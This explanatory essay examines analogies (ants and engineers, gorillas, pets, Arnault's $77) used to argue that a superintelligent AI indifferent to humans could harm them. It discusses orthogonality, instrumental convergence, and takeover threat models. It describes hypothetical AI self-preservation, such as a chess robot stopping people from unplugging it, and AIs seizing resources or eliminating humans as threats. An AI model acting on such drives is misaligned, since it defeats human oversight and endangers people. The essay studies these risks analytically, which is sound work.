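# Ants, Demons and Aliens: Analogies for AI That Is Indifferent to Humans

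## What indifference means and how it could harm people

Analogies for AI indifference compare an artificial intelligence (AI) system to some other powerful being that has no particular concern for people. Writers on the risks of advanced AI use them to explain how a system might do people great harm without any ill will towards them, a worry that films about hostile robots tend to obscure. The best-known analogy compares humans to ants whose nest is in the way of a building project. Other writers liken AI development to summoning a demon, or an AI system to an alien mind. Most of these analogies draw on a small set of ideas that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, set out between the late 1990s and 2012.

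### Four ways to wake a neighbour

Being indifferent to someone means giving their interests no weight in one's choices, without wishing them harm. Suppose a man drills into the wall of his flat at two in the morning and wakes the woman next door. He is indifferent if he knows she is there and drills anyway to put up a shelf, giving her sleep no weight. If he wants her to lose sleep, he is acting from malice, and if he thinks the flat next door is empty, he is acting from ignorance. A fourth possibility is outweighing, where he knows she is asleep and is sorry to wake her, but has to reach a burst pipe and gives more weight to stopping the flood than to her sleep.

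The woman next door hears the same drilling in every case, but each man would respond differently if circumstances changed. The malicious man would give up if the wall turned out to be soundproof, because he is drilling to disturb her. The mistaken man would stop if she knocked. The man with the burst pipe would use a quieter tool if he had one at hand, while the indifferent man wouldn't bother to look for one, even if doing so caused him no inconvenience.

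Suppose the value of a choice to the man is *B* + *wH*, where *B* is what he gets out of it, *H* is how things go for his neighbour, and *w* is the weight he gives her. Malice means *w* is negative, and indifference means *w* is zero. Outweighing means *w* is positive, but *B* is larger than the weighted harm to her. Ignorance is a mistake about *H* and can occur with any *w*. This definition of indifference doesn't require feelings, so it fits a machine that has none, provided the machine ranks outcomes.

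Someone who is indifferent in this sense can still behave well. If the man's neighbour can get him evicted, he waits until morning, because eviction would lower *B*. He would stop waiting if she lost her influence with the landlord.

### What the case for danger needs

A landlord can deal with a man who drills without caring whom he disturbs, but an indifferent superintelligence might be powerful enough to carry out its projects whether or not people objected. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people at nearly everything, from science to good judgement and dealing with others. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community, because they are not single intellects and do many things worse than one human brain. It leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious.

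According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a very intelligent AI would not necessarily be kind or come to see why people matter. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, which can serve any end, including counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be a flawless planner. Bostrom also argued that even if there are moral truths that would move anyone who fully grasped them, a superb planner might lack the faculty for grasping them. The thesis therefore implies that an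 AI could understand people very well and give them no weight, and that making it more intelligent would not necessarily change this.

It has proved hard to deny that a superintelligent AI could be indifferent to humans. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. When the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which premise he rejected, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". The more serious dispute is about how likely such indifference is. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), scenarios such as the paperclip maximiser (an AI whose one goal is to make as many paperclips as possible) are highly unrealistic, because in living organisms knowledge and values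 evolved together in the service of survival and growth. Bostrom had already granted part of this. He expected an evolved alien to care about food, injury or offspring, but thought an artificial mind need not care about any of them. The two sides therefore mostly disagree about which minds engineers will produce, and the orthogonality thesis, as worded, does not settle that.

How likely an AI system is to be indifferent is a question about alignment, the work of getting a system to pursue what its makers or users intend or value. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes the problem as making sure that artificial agents want what we want them to want. If that is hard, people could build an indifferent system without meaning to. Bostrom warned in 2012 that even someone who knew how to build the intelligence might find it difficult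 to give it a goal that respects humans, and that a system devoted to the decimals of pi would probably be easier to make. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, the physicist Max Tegmark used King Midas to show how a goal can go wrong when it is followed literally. Midas got the golden touch he had asked for, and his food turned to gold.

The difficulty of alignment is disputed. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), observed that image models trained on photographs do not leave the noses off faces, and suggested that values learnt from examples might come out about as close to the original. Tarsney is also unsure that reliable alignment will be difficult. The indifference comparisons also tend to skip the possibility that a misaligned system might still give people some weight, only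 too little or of the wrong kind. A failure of alignment therefore does not by itself produce *w* = 0.

An AI system with an odd but harmless-looking goal could still have reasons to act against people. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) gave the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play without power, so if it plans ahead, it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It also has a reason to acquire more computers and energy, because they would improve its chess. Omohundro (2008) wrote in the published introduction that it would do so "without regard for anyone else's safety". In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, he likened the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He called such tendencies drives and expected them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless the designers explicitly counteract them.

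Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people feel no urge to file a tax return, but they do it to stay out of trouble. Similarly, an indifferent AI could pursue these intermediate goals because they are useful, without craving power or resenting people.

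*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes this line of reasoning as part of the "standard model" in the field, but how widely it applies is contested. Tarsney models an agent who moves through a tree of choices and chance events, and asks what one can predict about the agent if its goals are unknown. If one position leaves open everything that another does and more, the agent can do at least as well there whatever it wants. Often, though, each position offers options that the other lacks. A key to the bank and a key to the laboratory open different doors, and which is more useful depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank every pair of options. The paper concludes that the thesis contains an element of truth but has limited predictive use, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which are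 the kind that the comparisons with ants and demons are about.

Grace objects to an earlier step in the argument. The argument works for an agent that takes every effective opportunity to advance its goal, but she doubts that useful systems must be like that. A system could use strategic plans and forecasts to make Walmart more profitable without ever seeking to control everything that might help.

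### Three routes to harm

A powerful system that gives people no weight can harm them only if its projects affect them. An indifferent mind on the far side of the galaxy, for example, would hurt nobody. The man with the drill can affect his neighbour by making noise, by running a cable to her meter and using her electricity, or by disabling her telephone so that she cannot ring the landlord.

The noise stands for side effects. People are neither useful nor threatening to the project, but they live in the area it affects, like the ants in Stephen Hawking's example of a flooded anthill. Humans can survive only in a narrow range of temperatures and air compositions, and crops are nearly as sensitive, so a large enough change to the planet is likely to hurt people unless someone takes care to prevent it. This kind of harm requires a system to operate on a large scale and near people, but not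 to have any plan concerning them.

The stolen electricity stands for the use of people's resources. Yudkowsky (2008) described this use literally in a famous line from a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The AI neither hates nor loves you, he wrote, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." People usually quote the line alone, but in the chapter it follows a scenario in which an AI works out how proteins fold, obtains custom-made proteins by courier, and within about a week has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom. Yudkowsky said that he had imagined the details and that there might be better ways to get the technology. He argued that an AI with such machinery would not need robot armies or blackmail because it could rearrange all the matter in the solar system, including human bodies, to suit its goal. He concluded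 that this would be fatal to people unless the AI specifically considered what happened to them when making its choices.

The sentence is weak if it refers only to the material in human bodies. Eight billion people weigh roughly 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms, less than one ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth. The argument is stronger when it includes the resources people live on. *But why would the AI kill us?* starts from the energy stored in the biosphere, and in a later wording that Caplan reproduces, Yudkowsky says that leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost. Competition for resources can bring goals that look compatible into conflict. Grace imagines one agent who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the agents would conflict if there were not enough energy for both projects.

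Bostrom thought that even an AI with a modest goal might not stop acquiring resources. An AI whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring them to check repeatedly that it had made 32, as long as it had no better use for them. He added that acquiring more may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't easily turn raw matter into something useful, or one constrained by rivals of similar power.

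The telephone stands for cases in which a system removes people because they are an obstacle. People can switch a system off, change its goals or build a competitor, so Bostrom wrote that an agent whose goal is to calculate pi would have reason to eliminate potential threats. He added in a footnote that humans might be threats and "certainly constitute physical resources". This route looks most like malice because the system harms people on purpose, but it does so only to stop them from interfering and would no longer have that reason once they couldn't.

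Self-protection need not lead to harm, because it can be purely defensive. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a post on Omohundro's website, lists measures such as tougher hardware, spare copies of data, dispersal over several locations and computer security, none of which requires hurting anyone. An AI protecting itself would also have reason to remove people only while they could do damage. A system far more capable than people may face little threat from them, so this route to harm is weaker at the level of superiority where the other two are strongest.

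### How an argument from analogy works

The case so far has rested on general claims about goals and means. An analogy is meant to reach the conclusion faster, by starting from a case the audience already knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the standard form of such an argument. The first premise is that a familiar case, the source, resembles another case, the target, in certain known respects. The second is that the source has some further feature. The conclusion is that the target probably, or at least plausibly, has that feature too. The entry illustrates this with the philosopher Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets. Mars, like the Earth, orbits the sun, turns on an axis and has moons. The Earth supports life, so Mars may too.

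Such an argument works only if a pattern of relations carries over from one case to the other, so counting resemblances does not show whether it is any good. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) stresses in *Analogy* that the things related may look nothing alike. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, use the example of an electric circuit and a plumbing system. Voltage drives current much as pressure drives water, even though copper wire does not resemble a water pipe.

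A disanalogy defeats an argument from analogy when it breaks the connection between the shared features and the inferred one. For example, physicists once modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid. The model depended on heat being conserved, as a fluid is, so the analogy stopped being a reliable guide when physicists found that heat is not conserved, even though heat and water still resemble each other in other ways. Differences that don't affect the connection are harmless, such as the fact that ants have six legs. A stronger objection to the ant comparison might be that humans build AI, whereas ants did not build the engineers. Even a disanalogy that defeats the argument does not show that its conclusion is false, because the conclusion may be true for other reasons.

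People also use arguments of this form to support weaker or stronger conclusions. Darwin thought the analogy with breeding domestic animals made natural selection probable in "some very slight degree", enough to justify a closer look. Someone comparing AI to something else may want only that, or may want to raise the listener's estimate of the danger, which requires the two cases to be much more alike. The researcher Matthew Barnett objects to most uses of analogy in this debate.

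Comparing an AI's relation to humans with humans' relation to ants can support two arguments. The first concludes that an AI would be indifferent to people: humans disregard ants because they are so far above them, so an AI far above humans would disregard people. The second assumes indifference and concludes that it could cause harm: if an AI did disregard people, its projects could destroy them as human projects destroy ants' nests. An AI that cared about people would be a counterexample to the first argument but not to the second.

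## The comparison with ants

Most of the famous versions of the ant comparison suppose that an AI might disregard people, then describe what would happen if it did. They differ mainly in what the humans in the comparison are building.

### Dams, roads and mosquitoes

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave his version in a 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit. A questioner remarked that people took him to believe in an evil AI like the one in the *Terminator* films, and asked how he would describe his own view. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* reports his answer that the real risk was competence, not malice. "You're probably not an evil ant-hater who steps on ants out of malice," Hawking said, but if you run a hydroelectric project and there is an anthill in the area you have to flood, that is "too bad for the ants". An extract in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's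 last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* shows that the passage appeared again, almost unchanged, in his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018).

Max Tegmark told nearly the same story to a columnist for Scientific American, which printed it in its October 2015 issue. His engineer discovers the anthill just before turning the water on, and goes ahead because his goals clash with the ants' and he is more powerful. Both men chose a hydroelectric plant, mentioned green energy, and finished by urging people not to end up as the ants. One may well have borrowed the story from the other, but the published versions don't show which.

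The writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris compared humans to ants in his June 2016 conference talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He said people don't hate ants but "annihilate them without a qualm" when ants seriously get in the way of a human goal. He worried that machines, whether or not they are conscious, "could treat us with similar disregard" (quoted in Davey, 2016, *Sam Harris TED Talk*).

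Elon Musk used a road instead of a dam. He was speaking in *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a documentary by Chris Paine that he was promoting in April 2018 (Ducharme, 2018, *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*). He said an AI with a goal would destroy humanity "as a matter of course" if humanity happened to be in the way. *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* quotes the rest of the remark: "We don't hate ants, we're just building a road. So, goodbye, anthill." An interviewer later reminded Musk that he used to say AI would think of people as house cats, before switching to anthills. Musk explained that he only meant that an AI need not hate people to destroy them, and called it "a risk not a prediction", according to the exchange reproduced on the blog apicciano.

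The idea is older than 2015. In *The Man on Putney Hill*, a chapter of H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds* (1898), a soldier says that the Martian invasion was never a war, any more than there is war between men and ants. Ants, he says, build their cities and fight their own wars until men want them out of the way. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis applied a similar idea to machines in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), an essay he wrote in 1989. He observed that people have "no qualms about killing mosquitos or cattle" and feared that "artilects", his word for artificial intellects, might come to regard people in the same way.

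Writers were still using the ant comparison in 2026. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock granted that within 200 years people might seem like ants to a superintelligence, which could dispose of them "easily, even inadvertently", but the rest of the extract shows that he was setting up a view he rejects. The journalist Jonathan Cook went further than Hawking or Musk had. In *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, he wrote that it seemed wise to assume a superintelligence would probably care about people no more than people care about ants or spiders. Hawking's warning applies if the AI's goals are not aligned with ours, whereas Cook infers the indifference itself from the gap in intelligence, so he needs the ant analogy to support a much stronger claim.

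### From the anthill to a conclusion

Spelled out, the argument behind the dam and the road has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligent AI would have far more power than people, much as people have far more power than ants.
2. The AI would give people's interests no weight.
3. Some of its projects would conflict with what people need.
4. Therefore people would lose wherever such a conflict arose.

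The comparison with ants is most useful for the last step. Engineers can flood an anthill to fill a reservoir without hating the ants, and nothing the ants do will make the engineers reconsider. Some retellings blur the difference between indifference and ignorance. In Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, the engineers "don't care or even notice". A superintelligence would hardly overlook eight billion people, so Tegmark's engineer, who sees the anthill and turns on the water anyway, is the better model.

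The gap between ants and engineers is no evidence that anything will ever be that far above people, so the premise about power needs separate support. Hawking argued that creators can make things more intelligent than themselves, since humans evolved from less intelligent ancestors and Einstein was smarter than his parents. He thought machines that redesigned themselves might exceed our intelligence by more than ours exceeds that of snails. Harris assumed that intelligence is information processing in a physical system, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. He added that electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no smarter than a team of MIT researchers could do 20,000 years of their work in a week.

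When AI could do only specific tasks, the roboticist Rodney Brooks likened talk of superintelligence to seeing better combustion engines and concluding that warp drives were around the corner, as Undark reports. His comparison is less convincing now. By 2026, according to Rafizadeh in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, thousands of OpenAI agents working together had produced a formal proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. But an AI that is better than people at mathematics can't necessarily do to them what engineers do to ants when they flood a valley for a dam. The engineers have bulldozers, money and government backing as well as larger brains.

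The comparison with ants merely illustrates the premise that an AI would give people no weight. It shows that a clever being can disregard a weaker one, which few people doubt, but not how common this is, let alone that a machine would do it. To reach Cook's conclusion, one would need a rule that regard shrinks as the gap in intelligence grows. Human behaviour doesn't follow such a rule closely, since many people are devoted to animals far less intelligent than themselves. People may also disregard ants for other reasons, such as doubting that ants feel anything, and those reasons might not apply to an AI thinking about humans.

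The comparison also assumes that AI's projects will conflict with people's. Ants and people both live on the ground, so any road people build may harm ants. Stock doubts that people and AI would share space in this way. In his view AI does best in a cold vacuum and "abhors water", while people live in a thin wet film on the surface of one planet and need little of the energy available to an advanced civilisation. He thinks a superintelligence would also find people useful, because they already work long hours to build its server farms and mine its rare earths.

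De Garis also expected artilects to leave the Earth for the stars, but in the same essay he worried that a shortage of materials might lead them to remove the "hungriest" of the inferior species first. His worry is reasonable even if Stock is right about where machines would rather be. They will start out on Earth, among human power stations and mines, and they would need a great deal of material from Earth to leave. People's usefulness might not last. In Stock's scenario for how an AI would get rid of humanity, the AI waits a century while people help build robots and train them to do everything that humans now do.

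### Ants did not build the engineers

Ants had no part in making humans or shaping what humans want, whereas people are making AI and trying to choose its aims. They can train a system, test it, and refuse to release it if they dislike the results. Human indifference to ants therefore does not show that an AI would be indifferent to humans.

An AI would not necessarily care about people just because they made it. Gray's *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it* (2026) describes the nightmare as a superintelligence "indifferent to the species that invented it", and there is no contradiction in that. A system that gives people no weight would not make an exception for its makers out of gratitude. Making the AI helps people only if they can give it the right aims, and the dispute is about how difficult that is.

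De Garis thought any such influence would wear off. He accepted that engineers could build intelligent machines that stay obedient, but his artilects experiment on their own structure, partly at random, and keep whatever works. Over many rounds, their "moral circuits" might change until they felt no sympathy for people, whatever rules their makers had first put in. Bostrom's account of instrumental goals suggests otherwise for an AI that plans ahead, which would have a reason to keep its final goals as they are. Whether that is good for people depends on whether the goals they gave it were good.

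Tegmark concluded that we want to design AI so that we don't end up as the ants. The objection that humans make AI, whereas ants did not make humans, therefore does little to weaken his warning or Hawking's, since both men were addressing people who still have time to act. It weakens Cook's far more, because Cook treats indifference as what one should expect from anything so clever.

### The ants at Musk's factory

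In February 2020, less than two years after Musk's "goodbye, anthill" remark, his car company Tesla was clearing 92 hectares of forest at Grünheide, near Berlin, for a factory. DW's *Tesla can cut down German forest for 'gigafactory'* (2020) cited German press reports that the company had to relocate forest ants, reptiles and five bats. The Local's *Bats, birds and ants evicted for new Tesla plant near Berlin* (2020) reported that workers would dig up numerous ant colonies with "shovels and little diggers" and move them elsewhere. Two environmental groups asked a court to stop the felling, but lost.

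Rarer animals can cause a builder more trouble. DW reported that, in a later case over the same site, conservation groups argued that felling trees could kill hibernating sand lizards and smooth snakes, both protected species. Tesla had already taken steps to relocate the animals, but the groups said it had not done enough.

Tesla may have made room for the ants at Grünheide without caring about them, because people who could cause it trouble objected. A man might likewise stop drilling only because his neighbour can have him evicted. A powerful builder can therefore give a weaker party no weight and still make room for it, provided that somebody else with power objects. At Grünheide, the objectors were other humans. If an AI stood as far above people as people stand above ants, the objectors would need power comparable to the AI's, and would perhaps be other AI systems that did care about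 people. People could fill the role themselves only if the gap were much smaller than the comparison assumes.

The help was also limited, since the ants lost their forest. And species often get protection from builders because they are rare. There are eight billion people, so a machine that copied this policy might not protect them until most of them were gone.

### Twenty quadrillion survivors

Ants are still abundant, although people have been burying and flooding anthills for thousands of years. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss et al., 2022) pools 489 studies and estimates that there are about 20 quadrillion ants (2 × 10¹⁶), give or take 5 quadrillion. It uses counts from measured areas of leaf litter to calculate the average density of ants in each kind of region, such as tropical savanna, and multiplies that by the region's area. It then adds estimates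 for ants in trees and workers that stay in the nest. Together, these ants contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, a fifth as much as all humans and more than all wild birds and mammals combined. *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) gives the number of ants as 2.5 million per person.

The count may be too low because it leaves out ants that live entirely underground and those in the northern forests. Fayle and Klimes suspect that it could be too high in another respect, because researchers probably prefer to sample undisturbed places and people have modified 55 per cent of the world's ice-free land. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023), a separate survey, gives a similar figure. It estimates the dry weight of all soil arthropods (insects, mites and their relatives) at 200 million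 tonnes, of which ants make up about a tenth, or roughly 20 million tonnes. If carbon makes up half of an ant's dry weight, the estimate by Schultheiss and colleagues comes to about 24 million tonnes.

Taken literally, the comparison implies that an indifferent superintelligence would destroy some towns, perhaps many, but that most people would be living outside them. Readers can easily miss this because the wording tends to shift between colonies and species. An article on Motherboard, written in support of Harris's talk, warns that an AI could destroy our species for the same reason that our species destroys ant colonies. But a builder who destroys a thousand colonies usually doesn't wipe out any species of ant.

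Some ants have fared much worse than others. In *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna*, Liu, Sarnat and colleagues used DNA from Fijian ants to work out how their populations had risen and fallen. They found that 79 per cent of the species that live only in Fiji were in decline, and that the decline began after people arrived about 3,000 years ago. Most of these species keep to intact forest at high altitude. Ants that live all over the Pacific, and those that people brought with them, generally did well in the disturbed lowlands. The researchers cannot pinpoint the exact cause, but the University of Maryland's *New Study Shows Island Ant Communities in Sharp Decline* reports that one of them, Evan Economo, thinks the evidence suggests that people were responsible. This is a more worrying precedent than the global total, although the declining species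 have not disappeared.

People would probably cope less well than ants. Biologists have named more than 15,700 species and subspecies of ants, and a disaster for one can leave the rest untouched, whereas humanity is a single species. Ants are also small. "If we were the size of ants we might pull through," says Wells's soldier, but human civilisation is too bulky to hide. Most importantly, people need breathable air, plants and fresh water, so even their most careless projects have left most of the planet fit for ants. A machine needs none of these things, so it would not have the same reason to keep the planet habitable.

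Extinction would therefore take a project that reached everywhere people can live. In Motherboard's example, someone tells a superintelligence to collect as much solar energy as possible, and it covers all the land on Earth with panels, destroying the biosphere. The land area of the Earth is about 160 million times the area of the forest at Grünheide. An AI could cause extinction without building on all of it, by heating the planet or changing the air, but the project would still have to be vast. The comparison with ants doesn't show that an AI would undertake such a project. Anyone who uses it to argue that AI would cause extinction is also relying on the argument that more resources help with almost any goal, even if they don't mention it.

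### Gorillas and goodwill

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), compared people to gorillas instead. Gorillas are much stronger than humans, but their survival now depends more on what humans decide than on anything gorillas do. Bostrom and Russell feared that humanity's future might come to depend on machines in the same way. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports a similar comparison by Musk, who said that when one species of primate became much smarter than the others, it pushed them into small corners of the world. He called this "one possible outcome for us".

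The gorilla comparison applies even if the stronger party isn't indifferent. Many people are fond of gorillas and pay to protect them. Gorillas are still in a bad position, because they can do nothing if people stop caring about them or if somebody wants the land more. People would be in the same position with an AI that gave their interests a good deal of weight. The ant comparison doesn't illustrate this risk, since no one thinks ants have human goodwill to lose.

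However, dependence is a milder conclusion than destruction, and it is compatible with things going well. The ant comparison shows more clearly how a stronger party can destroy a weaker one in passing, without deciding to. Russell's version also addresses part of the objection about makers. He pointed out that the ancestors of gorillas produced the line that led to humans, though by accident and with no chance to choose what humans would be like.

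The economics writer Noah Smith made nearly the same argument in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026). His pet rabbit bit his finger while trying to move a towel. The rabbit had nothing against him, and its small size kept him safe, whereas a tiger would have killed him. Smith argued that people keep pets that are smaller and weaker than they are, but have never had to think about the same precaution with intelligence, because nothing on the planet was more intelligent than they were.

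How well a weaker species does under a stronger one depends heavily on how much room it needs and how easily it breeds, as well as on how much the stronger species cares about it. People care far more about gorillas than about ants, yet there are very few mountain gorillas and 20 quadrillion ants.

### Whether the fear is borrowed from human nature

Some critics think that all these fears come from imagining machines as ambitious primates. "AI dystopias project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence," the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015. He said they rest on the assumption that very intelligent robots would want to depose their masters or take over the world. He thought it just as possible that AI would develop "along female lines", able to solve problems and with no wish to dominate anyone. Michael Shermer, who writes about science and scepticism, quoted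 this passage in *Apocalypse A.I.* (2017) as part of his own case, and called the doomsday scenarios a false analogy between natural and artificial intelligence. Rafizadeh made much the same point in 2026, arguing that humans evolved amid scarcity and tribal competition and that an artificial mind need not inherit the results.

The objection works well against some of what Musk says. In the same documentary, he described a possible AI as an "immortal dictator", which sounds like a human tyrant who never dies. The objection is much weaker against the anthill comparison, because an engineer who floods an anthill has no ambition to rule the ants. Hawking brought up ants to get away from the evil robots of films. According to Motherboard, a machine devoted to making paperclips would be neither hateful nor belligerent, but it could still use up everything people need. Omohundro's chess robot has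 no wish to dominate anyone either. Motherboard turns the charge of projection against people who assume that a superintelligence will share our motives, comparing them to a grasshopper that tells its friends humans love perching on blades of grass.

Shermer also borrows an argument from the science writer Michael Chorost. If an AI wants anything, Chorost wrote, it will live in a world of rewards and punishments, "including punishments from us for behaving badly". But the threat would restrain an indifferent AI only while people could carry it out, so the argument depends on how powerful the AI is relative to people.

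The reply does not answer a subtler form of the objection, that indifference is itself a human habit people project onto machines, along with the lust for power. Common Dreams' *An AI Smarter Than the Humans Running Things Now?*, published in August 2026, argues that people model their picture of a superintelligence on the humans who have been running the world. It points to the human intelligence that organised the slave trade and administered famines while being "indifferent to every life and watershed it consumed". Rafizadeh asks whether intelligence at its highest might favour kindness and cooperation instead.

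But evolution gave humans sympathy and love for their children as well as rivalry. A machine that inherits none of these would have no urge to dominate people, but also no particular reason to spare them. Rafizadeh reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has proposed that engineers deliberately build something like "maternal instincts" into AI. There would be little need for this if kindness came with intelligence.

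## How humans treat weaker animals, and how much care would be enough

People treat many animals better than they treat ants, and some much worse. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 97 per cent of American pet owners said their pets were part of the family. Governments protect about 17 per cent of the world's land and inland waters, according to the UN-backed *Protected Planet Report 2024*. But people also slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and many of the birds spend their few weeks of life in crowded sheds. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018) estimated that livestock contain about 14 times as much carbon as all wild mammals, which have lost much of their habitat to farms.

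### Pets, parks and chickens

Many pet owners pay large vet's bills for an animal that will never repay them. An AI that cared this much about people would give them a large positive *w*, in the terms of the drilling example. It might still decide where they lived and whether they had children, as owners do for their pets.

Conservationists usually care more about a species than about each animal in it. In 2018 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the mountain gorilla to a less severe threat category because its numbers had risen above 1,000. An AI with the same attitude to people could keep a few thousand of them in good health and consider that enough, while its projects displaced the other eight billion.

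Chickens are numerous because people eat them and their eggs. A farmer may care somewhat about his hens' suffering and still keep them in cages, because otherwise his rivals would undercut him. People might likewise survive in large numbers because they were useful to an AI, but live miserably. They might also stop being useful. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car. He wrote that the remaining horses are there because some people like having them around.

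People can care about how animals are treated without caring whether any exist. A reader who commented on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, another of Soares's posts from 2023, loathed factory farming and would have spent a large part of their own resources to end it. They liked chickens, but would "not bat an eyelid" at a future without them. An AI that cared about humans in this way might treat living people well but see no reason for there to be any more of them.

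People care somewhat about most of these animals, but many still do badly because people care more about getting their meat or land. Whether a little care would be enough to save people from an AI depends partly on how much the AI would have to give up to spare them.

### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Some people who want AI development to go faster argue that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), answered them with a calculation. Suppose an AI builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. The Earth would lose its sunlight unless the AI left a gap in the shell. The Earth's radius *R* is about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres, and its distance *d* from the Sun is about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. At that distance the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area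 4π*d*², and the Earth intercepts a disc of area π*R*². Its share is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

The same share of $170 billion, roughly the fortune of the French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, is about $77. Arnault could afford to send you $77, but you would be unwise to count on it, because he has no wish for you to have the money. An AI that gave people no weight would likewise have no wish for them to have sunlight. If *w* = 0, nothing good that happens to people counts in favour of leaving the gap, so even a tiny loss of *B* is reason enough not to leave it. Yudkowsky added that even if Arnault gave $77 to things at random, he would run out of money before he reached three billion of them, so any particular cause would probably get nothing.

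The argument assumes that some AI will want all the sunlight it can get. Yudkowsky thinks companies will keep building AIs until one does. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he wrote, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. He also gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that contests every pawn without any human passion. He said a version that let its opponent have a pawn or two once its win was certain would be no simpler to build.

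A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* offers a counterexample from the game of Go. The program AlphaGo often gave away points late in a game and won by the smallest possible margin, apparently because its goal was to win, not to win by a lot. An AI with a goal it could finish might also leave some sunlight unused. But AlphaGo's play involved no care for its opponent, and in a closer game it would have played to keep those points. People who relied on sunlight that one AI left unused would also need every other AI to leave them alone.

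Other readers objected to the choice of Arnault. One put his charitable giving at around $100 million, more than a million times $77, so anyone who expected him to give something to the less fortunate would have been right. Another noted that people would only be asking a superintelligence to let them keep what they already had. A third replied that Arnault chooses his own causes, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and that a superintelligence might prefer many causes to people. It could also point out that humans set aside only fragments of land for other species, mostly when this required little sacrifice. Someone else answered that people differ from most possible causes because they already exist, so an AI cannot avoid deciding what happens to them.

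Yudkowsky had said that he meant the comparison narrowly and was not claiming that Arnault had never done any good. The comparison answers people who think an AI would spare the Earth just because it would have to give up so little to do so. But if an AI did care slightly about people, how little it had to give up would matter a great deal, and several readers complained that the essay didn't address this possibility.

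### Christiano's trillionth

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, had raised it the year before in a reply to Soares. He guessed that an AI could increase its resources by somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth by killing everyone. He thought sparing people would set the AI back mainly by delaying it, rather than by reducing the sunlight it could use. An AI that built factories as fast as it could would wreck the climate, and keeping the Earth habitable might slow it down by about a month. Christiano argued that even a faint preference about whether people lived or died would matter more to the AI than such a small gain in resources.

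He thought an AI would quite likely have a faint preference in people's favour. A trillionth of humanity's resources comes to about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods they doubt exist. In the longer exchange collected in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?* (2024), he estimated that humans would give well over a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weaker creatures. Humans are the only known example of a highly intelligent species, so he found it odd to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind.

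Christiano also saw reasons specific to AI to expect some kindness. Developers train AI systems to imitate people, who are sometimes kind, and reward them for at least appearing kind. If an AI ends up with a messy collection of preferences, one of them might well concern the people around it. Competition would do little to remove a preference that takes a trillionth of an AI's resources to satisfy.

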